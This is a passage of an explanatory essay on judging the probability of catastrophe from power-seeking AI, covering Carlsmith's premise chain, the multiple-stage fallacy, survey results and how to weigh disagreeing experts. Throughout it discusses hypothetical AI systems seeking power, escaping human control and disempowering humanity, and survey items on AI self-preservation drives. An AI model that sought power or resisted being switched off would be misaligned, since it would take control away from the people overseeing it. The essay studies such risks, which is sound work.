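| 5. Humanity loses power | 93% | 57% | 24% |

With Carlsmith's numbers for the other premises, the updated probabilities multiply to 1.5%, the same answer she got from the columns.

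A writer who goes by AronT thinks this is the most important of the three faults. People usually estimate the risk from AI because somebody else thinks it is high. If premise 3 comes true, a sceptic learns something about neural networks, but also that the people who predicted it understood something she didn't. AronT compares her to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer. After those losses, the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even without any new information about Boeing. AronT also looked at the numbers reviewers gave for Carlsmith's premises and found that people who were more worried about one premise tended to be more worried about others, but told readers to put almost no trust in that result.

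How much she should update depends on how much the two sides disagreed about the premise. Many sceptics also expect very capable AI, so if premise 1 comes true, she should trust the worried researchers only slightly more.

Assuming an earlier premise is true can give her reasons to lower her probability for a later one, as well as reasons to raise it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. If he is right, premise 5 is likely once premise 4 is true. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking of revising his probability for premise 5 for this kind of reason. But he thought that if an AI system had visibly killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, governments might ban the research and threaten to bomb countries that continued it.

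### Avoiding numbers near 100%

To arrive at the market's 75%, bettors must have given Trump something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and, if he did, an 80% chance of winning at the convention. Yudkowsky notes how overconfident these estimates would have sounded without a market to back them up, especially to people who have read that things they feel 90% sure of happen less than 90% of the time. But a person who never goes above 80% for any stage can't give a six-stage event more than 26%, even if the event is almost certain.

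Splitting a premise into steps can lower someone's estimate without any new evidence. Suppose someone agrees with Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5, but is given the premise as two steps: AI systems first take control of several countries, and then of the rest. Her two numbers should still multiply to about 40%, for example 63% and 63%. If she writes 50% for each because both feel uncertain, she gets 25%, which lowers her risk estimate by more than a third. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

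Soares says that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects this habit. The 5% falling in that range is weak evidence for this, since any other answer between 1.6% and 12.5% would fit equally well. Carlsmith's probabilities for single premises also range from 40% to 95%, so he clearly wasn't writing 50% every time.

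Avoiding extreme probabilities can also make an estimate too high. If the probability of premise 3 should be 0.1% and a reader writes 2% because smaller numbers feel extreme, her estimate for the whole chain is twenty times too high. Avoiding extremes lowers the estimate only when most of the premises should have high probabilities.

### Routes that skip a premise

Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the convention, but Trump arrived with enough delegates to avoid one, so he didn't need that stage. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mistake mattered much to the forecast, but he has often seen it elsewhere.

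For Carlsmith's chain, the full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises are true) + P(catastrophe and at least one premise is false).

The chain estimate covers only the first term. Carlsmith thinks the second is fairly small, because almost any story in which AI systems permanently take over includes premises 1, 4, 5 and 6. A takeover could more easily happen without premises 2 and 3. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. A company might accidentally deploy a system that didn't look attractive to deploy, or alignment might be fairly easy and people might still get it wrong. Carlsmith doubts that such cases make up more than half of the risk. If they made up exactly half, the total would be twice the chain estimate. AronT also thinks people exaggerate the problem of missing routes.

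Missing routes matter more when a reader gives one premise a very low probability. Someone who gives premise 3 a probability of 2% has to consider what happens in the other 98% of cases. With Carlsmith's numbers for premises 1 and 2, there is a 51% chance that people can build these systems, have strong incentives to, and find that safe ones aren't much harder to build. If carelessness still leads to catastrophe in one in a hundred of those cases, that adds about 0.5 percentage points to the risk, roughly twice the 0.26% she got by multiplying all the premises together.

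### Is it a fallacy?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the product rule for conditional probabilities is false. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that people misuse the rule, by treating optional stages as necessary or by not conditioning properly, but he thinks others have picked up the name and forgotten those details. Anyone who rejects a chain estimate should be able to point to the wrong number or the missing route.

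Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk 2016), Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional. For instance, his probability that the cryonics company would go bankrupt covered only cases in which society hadn't already collapsed. He had looked for other ways cryonics could work and found none that added more than a fraction of a per cent. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance how high the probability had to be for him to sign up.

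He admitted that it's really hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen. One reader of the exchange gave an example. Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would raise the probability of nearly every later step. With about 30 steps, nobody could think through all such explanations.

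Kaufman still defends the method because businesses use it successfully to predict how many people will buy something. They estimate how many will see an advertisement, how many of those will click on it, and so on, which he says works much better than guessing the final number. But a company's numbers are already conditional because it can count the people who reach each step, and there is no similar way to count the worlds in which premise 3 came true.

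Good forecasters also break predictions into stages. A participant in an earlier forecasting tournament recalled that the top forecasters did this all the time. Another forecaster said it helps in geopolitics because people tend to overestimate the chance that a quarrel becomes a war. The longest chain that forecaster remembered using had four steps. Some AI forecasting programs also work in stages. One program described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the US will halve by 2040, because many things would have to succeed together.

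Carlsmith defends splitting claims into stages because some claims really do require many things to go a certain way. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it makes sense to break the prediction into parts, because you could overlook how much it requires if you gave only a single overall probability. The parts have to be chosen well, though, and anything that makes several stages more likely should be a premise itself. Silver, for example, could have asked how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner, and then how likely he was to win if he was one and if he wasn't.

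Carlsmith's three-premise version keeps premises 1 and 3, drops the one on incentives, and combines the last three into the single premise that the misaligned systems people deploy will disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. Soares's total for this version was 77%. He then guessed that the six-premise version would give him a lower total, and his quick estimates of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% multiply to 69%. That 8-point difference is small compared with the gap between 5% and 77%, so the number of premises can't explain most of his disagreement with Carlsmith.

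Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses an even shorter argument, with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. This leaves little room for a mistake in conditioning, but the second premise contains almost everything people disagree about, so a layperson would have to judge alignment, corporate behaviour and government responses all at once.

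### A dispute over five stages

People can agree on how to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy and still disagree about whether someone has committed it. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that they can then kill or disempower everyone. He knew about the fallacy and said he was conditioning on the earlier stages. He thought Silver's case was different because if Trump passed three stages, he would very likely pass the rest.

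Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the blogger committed all three faults anyway. The two 30% figures show why this is plausible. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than the blogger expected, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising the second figure to 60% would double his total to 5.2%.

Harms also lists missing routes, including people who deliberately use an AI system to kill. The blogger gave misuse a probability of 8%, three times his figure for misalignment. He was right to leave it out of the 2.6%, which covers only misalignment. But a reader who wants to know how likely AI is to cause any kind of catastrophe could easily mistake 2.6% for the answer.

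### Long lists of dangers, and survival as a chain

People who argue that AI is dangerous can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a project can go fatally wrong in ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance. The chance that at least one happens is about 10%. Someone who gives each a 5% chance instead, because 5% seems suitably small, gets about 40%. In a similar example from Harms, a person who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in that year. If she does the same for each of a hundred years, she has given AI about a 63% chance of killing everyone in that time.

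Image generators now make pictures people like. A sceptic could once have listed everything they must get right to do so, beginning with hands, and concluded that they would almost never get it all right. The mistake would have been to treat the problems as independent. When this example came up in a debate about AI risk, someone replied that developers had improved image generators by trial and error, which was possible because a bad picture does little harm. The same approach may not work for a system that could kill people the first time it fails.

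Soares points out that survival can also be written as a chain of conditions. If it requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, someone trying to be moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. He uses these numbers, which aren't his own estimates, to show that whichever outcome is described as needing several stages tends to get the low probability.

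Carlsmith tried to check for bias by rewriting his argument as a case that humanity will be fine. Soares thinks this check couldn't have worked. In the rewritten argument, humanity is fine if any of the six premises fails, so giving each premise a moderate probability still pushes the chance of catastrophe down towards 1 in 64.

Carlsmith found the survival chain helpful, but replied that humanity doesn't need all three conditions. It might have less than 20 years and still succeed, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. So the survival chain has missing routes too. A reader who gives catastrophe 5% and this kind of survival 22.5% still has to decide how the futures in the remaining 72.5% end.

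### Judging the whole at once

Psychologists have found that direct estimates are biased too, often in the opposite direction from estimates built from a chain of steps. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a combination of several. Their choices suggested that they judged the combination to be about as likely as its parts, so they overestimated the chance that all of several events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

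Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe bets of this kind in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back after each draw. Most preferred the seven draws, which had a 48% chance of success, to the single draw, which had a 50% chance. People also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which had a 52% chance.

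*Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, by Carlson and Yates, reports similar errors in later experiments. People very often rated "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone, which can't be true. This pattern would arise if people took something like an average of the two probabilities. Carlsmith's six probabilities average 64%, but their product is 5.1%, so someone who judges the chain by averaging could easily think it more likely than not.

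The size of the error varies a lot. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, concluded that people use different strategies in different situations. A related error is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. According to Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, the fallacy appears in 80% or more of judgements about some events and in very few judgements about others. So we can't correct a direct estimate of AI risk by dividing it by a standard number.

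The two biases affect different methods of estimating. A person who gives the whole story one number is likely to go too high if it has many steps that each sound plausible. A person who gives each step a number and multiplies avoids that mistake, but any failure to condition each step on the earlier ones carries into the product. I expect this second problem to be the larger one when the chain is long, most premises deserve high numbers and one unknown affects several of them. When the chain is short or the steps are largely unrelated, the product is probably more trustworthy than the direct estimate.

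A direct estimate can also be too low. If catastrophe could happen in many separate ways, people may underestimate the chance that at least one of them occurs, as they did with the marbles.

### The Good Judgment project

Good Judgment collected the superforecasters' estimates for Carlsmith's argument under a $231,000 contract from Open Philanthropy, his employer. The first 21 superforecasters, 10 self-described AI experts and 11 generalists, initially made their forecasts alone. Another 12 then joined them on a shared platform, where they discussed the questions as a team. The published medians come from everyone's last forecast in May 2023.

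One of the AI experts gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged the two sets in the public spreadsheet.

Multiplying the superforecasters' final medians for premises 1 through 4 gives about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far from Carlsmith's 13.5%. The estimates diverge after premise 4. The superforecasters' 5% for premise 5 lowers their product to 0.5%, and their 40% for premise 6 lowers it to 0.2%.

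On two separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, arrives by 2070. They gave a 6% chance that, if it does, out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these answers imply a risk of about 2.4%, compared with their direct estimate of 1%.

The 0.2%, 1% and 2.4% estimates do not all answer the same question. The 2.4% allows another 130 years for the catastrophe and includes catastrophes that skip some of Carlsmith's premises, but it excludes any caused by AGI that arrives after 2070. The kinds of AI system differ too, since the same group gave premise 1 a probability of 80% and AGI by 2070 only 40%. A forecaster could believe, without contradiction, in a 1% risk by 2070 and a further 1.4% over the following 130 years.

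The 0.2% and the 1% are closer in meaning. If the product of the medians reflects how individual forecasters thought, premise 5 is the most likely source of the gap. Raising it from 5% to 24% would bring the product up to 1%. No other premise could do that alone, because premise 4 would have to rise to 120%, and raising premise 6 to 100% would bring the product to only 0.5%. So it's worth asking whether, before writing 5%, the superforecasters really imagined a world in which AI systems had already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage.

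Good Judgment knew about the problem, and asked the forecasters whether the product of their probabilities differed much from the number they would have given directly, and in which direction. A higher direct estimate doesn't by itself show which of the two is wrong. We would expect one if people condition badly, but also if they overestimate the chance that several events all happen, as in the marble experiments.

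Kokotajlo's premise probabilities multiply to 44%, but his stated estimate is 65%, which raises the same puzzle at higher probabilities. If other routes explain the whole difference, catastrophe would have to follow in about 38% of the cases where at least one premise is false. If the difference instead arises because his premise probabilities are too low, and he keeps his 77% for premise 1, the other five, which he put between 75% and 98%, would have to average about 97%.

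### Estimating both ways

A reader can look for mistakes by comparing her direct estimate of the probability of catastrophe with the one she gets by multiplying her probabilities for the premises. She should write down the direct estimate first, so that the product doesn't influence it, and use the same deadline and definition of catastrophe for both. Then she goes through the premises in order. Before giving each probability, she writes a few sentences about the world in which all the earlier premises are true, including who turned out to be right. After multiplying, she adds some probability for routes to catastrophe that skip a premise.

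Suppose the reader who gives premise 3 a probability of 2% also directly estimates the probability of the whole catastrophe at 2%. Her chain estimate is 0.26%, nearly eight times lower. To find the source of the gap, she works out how high she would have to raise the probability of each premise to close it alone. She would have to raise premise 3 to about 16%. Raising any other premise would not be enough, since even 100% for premise 5 would bring the product to only 0.64%.

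She also has to count the cases in which alignment is easy but carelessness still leads to catastrophe, which added 0.5%. With these included, premise 3 needs a probability of only about 12%, roughly that of three heads in a row. If she can believe that, her 2% for premise 3 was too low. Otherwise, she should lower her direct estimate to about 0.8%, unless she can name another route she had in mind.

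Averaging 2% and 0.26% would hide the mistake. Her doubts about Thorstad's argument had already given her a reason to raise her probability for premise 3 to 4.8%. With that number and the extra route, her total comes to about 1.1%.

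## Who counts as an expert on which claim

The reader has corrected some mistakes in her own reasoning, but she still can't check premise 3 against evidence about neural networks. She depends on people who can, and they disagree.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that nearly everyone depends on others for most of what they know. A person can be sure that smoking causes lung cancer without having read a single study. She has no evidence herself, but she has good reason to think that other people do. Specialists rely on one another too. Hardwig gave the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment, so each had to trust the others about most of it. He concluded that accepting an expert's view can be more rational than thinking a question through oneself, because a layperson's reasoning is likely to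 be worse.

This doesn't tell her what to do when experts disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considers a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and can't check what either says. She could still consider how they argue, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials they have, what interests or biases might sway them, and how often they have been right before. She can try the first four now, but few predictions about premise 3 can be checked yet, so she would have to judge the experts' track records on other questions.

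### Watching experts argue

Goldman thought a novice could learn something from a debate even if she couldn't follow the technical reasons. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps repeating himself, the first probably knows more.

Suppose a non-technical reader follows the dispute over instrumental convergence, which Carlsmith conceded was one of the weakest parts of his report. She could take the concession as evidence that critics such as Thorstad have a point, or count it in Carlsmith's favour, since a writer who points out his own weak spots has probably been careful elsewhere. Only someone who understands the objections can tell how much they weaken his argument.

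Goldman warned that a quick, smooth reply may show only that a person has practised. Soares often defends his book in public, so even if he were wrong, he would probably do better in front of an audience than a sceptic who rarely discusses the subject.

A novice can more easily notice when an expert has answered the wrong question, for example by dismissing premise 3 because today's chatbots make silly mistakes, or by defending it with a list of failures that might be easy to fix. To spot either error, she needs to know exactly what the premise claims, but she doesn't need to know any machine learning.

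### Credentials, premise by premise

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton thinks a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is not unreasonable. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that LeCun has put the risk below 1% and that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99%. The award is good evidence that Hinton and LeCun understand neural networks, but a novice can't use it to decide which of them to believe about extinction.

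Whether AI will cause extinction is only partly a question about neural networks. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment, against the view of most medical researchers. Trespassers are easy to miss because they are experts on something, and they may not notice that they have left their field.

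Ballantyne also discusses questions that span several fields, where almost everyone is trespassing on some part. Carlsmith's chain is one example.

| Premise | People with relevant knowledge | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build by 2070 | Machine-learning researchers, chip specialists | How to forecast decades ahead |
| 2. Strong incentives | Economists, people who run AI businesses | Whether narrower systems could do the same work |
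| 3. Alignment is much harder | Alignment researchers, other machine-learning researchers | What companies and regulators will accept |
| 4. High-impact failures | Security specialists, engineers who study accidents | What future AI systems will be able to do |
| 5. Humanity loses power | Specialists in government, defence and infrastructure | The same, and how such systems might cooperate |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | Moral philosophers | What a world run by AI would be like |

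When a machine-learning professor says that governments would simply switch a dangerous system off, he is making a claim about premise 5, which a retired general might know more about. The professor's opinion of premise 3 deserves more weight. A reader who chooses experts separately for each premise can trust the professor on premise 3 without adopting his estimate for the whole chain.

Experts sometimes succeed outside their own field. Francis Crick trained as a physicist before he helped discover the structure of DNA. A machine-learning researcher's general sense of how model training goes wrong may carry over to alignment, even if she has never worked on it. It would help to know whether she has at least read about alignment.

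### How well machine-learning researchers know alignment

Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part in his survey. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that power helps with almost any objective. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name, while 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the results in the paper.) The alignment problem was more familiar, but a third had at most heard the name. Many people who build AI systems have therefore never studied the argument behind premise 3.

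People who don't know a technical term may still understand the idea behind it. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for fitting a model to data by making its average error small, though most of them probably do this for a living. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

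People who knew more about AI safety ideas tended to be more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with it.

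The evidence for this is thin. Fewer than a quarter of the sample knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% represents about four people. Knowing instrumental convergence correlated at 0.23 with disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey. Their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, so that part of the results probably includes only seven of them. People who join such a fellowship are worried about AI and well read on it, so including them strengthens the correlation.

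Worry may also lead to familiarity, because a person who finds AI frightening has more reason to read about alignment than one who finds the worry silly. In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but he couldn't show that the warnings had any effect. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have had some effect, though five minutes of reading is a weak test.

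Other surveys don't show the same link. Among the 89 people in the Harvard audience, Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between how much people had read about the risk and how high their estimates were before the talk. The audience had chosen to come, so those who had read less were probably still more worried than most people who know little about AI.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest surveys of machine-learning researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their estimates of the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three wordings of the question, chosen at random.

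| Cause named in the question (2023) | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The researchers also rated a catastrophe from losing control of AI (second row) as more likely than a catastrophe from AI advances of any kind, even though the broader category includes the narrower one. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce in groups this large. Naming a specific cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Experts in machine learning evidently make some of the same mistakes with probabilities as everyone else.

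None of these numbers is an estimate for premise 3, but other answers come closer. After reading a summary of the alignment problem, 57% of respondents said it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. The survey also listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, such as finding unexpected ways to achieve goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not. A reader could use the first result to support premise 3 and the second to argue against it. However, premise 3 compares safe systems with dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy, and no question covered that comparison.

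Critics doubted the survey as a whole. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to its framing of the questions and connected it with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Worried researchers would also raise the results if they were more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation didn't mention risk, that respondents received $50, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%.

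This is a good answer to the charge that enthusiasts produced the 5%, but it also means that many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the question. Respondents could choose the option "I can't remember thinking about this", and those who did are novices on extinction, even with a degree in machine learning.

Grace also considers whether researchers write 5% when they mean something tiny. She thinks this is unlikely, because someone who believes 0.0001% and is rounding to a whole number would write 0% or 1%. But members of the public may have overstated tiny probabilities in much this way when the Forecasting Research Institute tried two answer formats. Grace's better argument is that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so more thought doesn't seem to bring estimates close to zero.

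The next survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median for the general wording rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can double when a fairly small share of them raise their answers. About 10% of those invited responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues the team drew its invitees from.

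The spread of answers matters more to a novice than the median. Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the survey's respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. He takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything. That seems right about the size of the risk, but a sceptic still can't say that nobody who understands the technology takes extinction seriously, because about half the respondents gave it at least a 10% chance.

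These answers are now almost two years old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison shows at most a rough change of mood.

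### Researchers who chose the field because they were worried

Safety researchers have studied premise 3 more closely than anyone else. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. They included staff of OpenAI and of research groups at Oxford and Berkeley. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%. One person said 2% and another said 96%.

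These numbers are far above the 5% in the AI Impacts surveys, but the question was broader. As one respondent noted, a future much better than the present could count as a loss if it might have been better still. Bensinger also asked how likely the same loss was as a result of too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. Bensinger, who works in the field himself, had earlier predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than 10% to a claim much like this one. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who worked on safety research or strategy at those organisations did (58%), so he had overestimated how worried his colleagues were.

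The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

Specialists can give higher estimates than other people even if studying the subject teaches them nothing. Most philosophers who specialise in religion believe in God, while most other philosophers don't, probably partly because believers are more drawn to the subject. Suppose 1,000 equally capable people look into the risk from AI. After reading the same material, 300 of them put it at 1%, 400 at 10% and 300 at 30%, for an average of 13%. Now suppose that 1% of the least worried group, 5% of the middle group and 30% of the most worried group go to work on AI safety. The field then has 113 researchers, whose average estimate is 26%,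 while the 887 people who stayed out average 12%.

A novice who surveyed only the specialists would get an average estimate twice that of the whole group, even though nobody in the example reasoned badly. If she knew this had happened, she should discount the specialists' numbers. But the people who joined first may have been better at recognising a real danger, and then she would be discounting the most accurate estimates. She can't tell from a survey which of these is the case.

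Career choice can also lower estimates. People who expect AI to be useful and manageable are more likely to make a career of building it, and some who become frightened leave. Kestin and Soares similarly say that the AI Impacts respondents' choice of career and sense that alignment is solvable could bias them towards low numbers. The safety researchers' estimates may therefore be too high and the machine-learning researchers' too low, so the gap between them is a poor measure of what the safety researchers have learned.

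This problem affects the academic philosophers who reviewed Carlsmith's report less, because most of them specialised in other subjects. They had less reason to be worried about AI before reading it, but they also knew less about machine learning.

### When agreement adds little

Goldman argued that counting experts can mislead a novice. If three weather apps forecast rain but all take their data from the same weather service, the second and third add no evidence. Likewise, if a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he says, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right, because they would have agreed even if he were wrong.

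*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. It warns that their answers aren't independent judgements and probably echo their training data, which includes published surveys of experts. Counting the models as 241 more experts would mostly mean counting those surveys again.

International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton approved of the 10% figure on BBC Newsnight after Hubinger's statement. Hinton had been warning about extinction for years, so he wasn't just repeating Hubinger's opinion. But he was responding to a number already in the news and might have called 5% or 20% reasonable too, so his remark supports Hubinger's worry more than it supports the 10% figure.

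The same week, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano can assess the arguments himself, but alignment researchers read one another's work and often share employers, so a mistake in an argument they share could mislead many of them at once.

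The philosopher David Coady argued, against Goldman, that a person who accepts everything an expert says may still have chosen that expert carefully, and that the choice is evidence about the expert. If twenty doctors send their own families to the same surgeon, a patient learns something about the surgeon, even though none of the doctors has examined her. Similarly, an engineer who trusts Christiano on alignment because she has seen his other predictions about training come true gives a novice a reason to trust him too, while someone who trusts him because he is famous does not.

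Some studies are designed so that experts influence one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and usually see the group's answers between rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks from AI a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, for example over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Seeing others' answers can help an expert correct a mistake, but it can also draw her towards the majority. The final agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if 272 people had reached the same answer separately. The $100 billion threshold is also only a tenth of the trillion dollars in premise 4.

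Experts who seem to agree may also be talking about different events. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares Hubinger's figure with two others. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. All three are worried, but a reader can't average their numbers, and none of the numbers is a probability for premise 3.

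Sceptics copy one another as well. In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Some may have examined the problem, but the idea is so familiar that many could have just picked it up from others.

### Who gains from a warning

Many of the people who warn about AI work for companies that build it. Some critics call the warnings marketing, because they make the product sound powerful. But AI companies also have reasons to sound reassuring, because a frightened public may demand strict laws. Coxon said that the warnings are not a "marketing stunt" and that executives express fears in private that they soften for the press. According to the L.A. Times, he also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of downplaying the power of what they are building. The companies' public statements could therefore either exaggerate or understate the danger.

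People usually trust a statement more when it goes against the speaker's interest. A tobacco company's chemist who said in 1960 that cigarettes cause cancer had little to gain by it. This rule is harder to apply to an AI researcher, because a warning can hurt his employer with regulators but help it with investors. Coxon's case is clearer, since he gave up his job, although a public resignation can also bring attention and influence.

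Some researchers point out their own conflicts of interest. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. Neel Nanda, also of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. He may be right about his work, but anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job has a motive to believe something similar. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative.

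Outside the companies, safety organisations depend on donors who think the danger is serious. Grace says that this didn't affect the AI Impacts survey, because money for such work was easy to find and much of it went on paying respondents to reduce bias. Her answer is plausible for one survey, but it doesn't show that funding has no effect on the rest of the field. Sceptics have interests too. An academic who studies discrimination by algorithms competes for attention and grants with researchers who study extinction risk, and an investor may lose money if governments restrict AI. Hanania's essay on which experts to trust carries an advertisement for Mechanize, an AI company that is hiring engineers.

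Discounting everyone with a stake in the answer would leave the reader with almost nobody to ask. She can instead look for claims on which people with different interests agree. Hubinger still works for Anthropic, while Coxon left and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and Coxon says it is racing to build systems it can't fully control. Their agreement is some evidence for premise 3, and it's hard to explain by money alone. But they worked at the same company, so they may have got their views from the same colleagues.

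## What forecasting records say about experts, forecasters and the public

Goldman's last test is how often an expert has been right before. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, but since 2022 researchers have also asked people who estimated the risk from AI to forecast smaller events, such as an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare the accuracy of experts, forecasters and the public.

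### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute called its 2022 contest the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament because it wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. From June to October, in four stages, they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both in teams.

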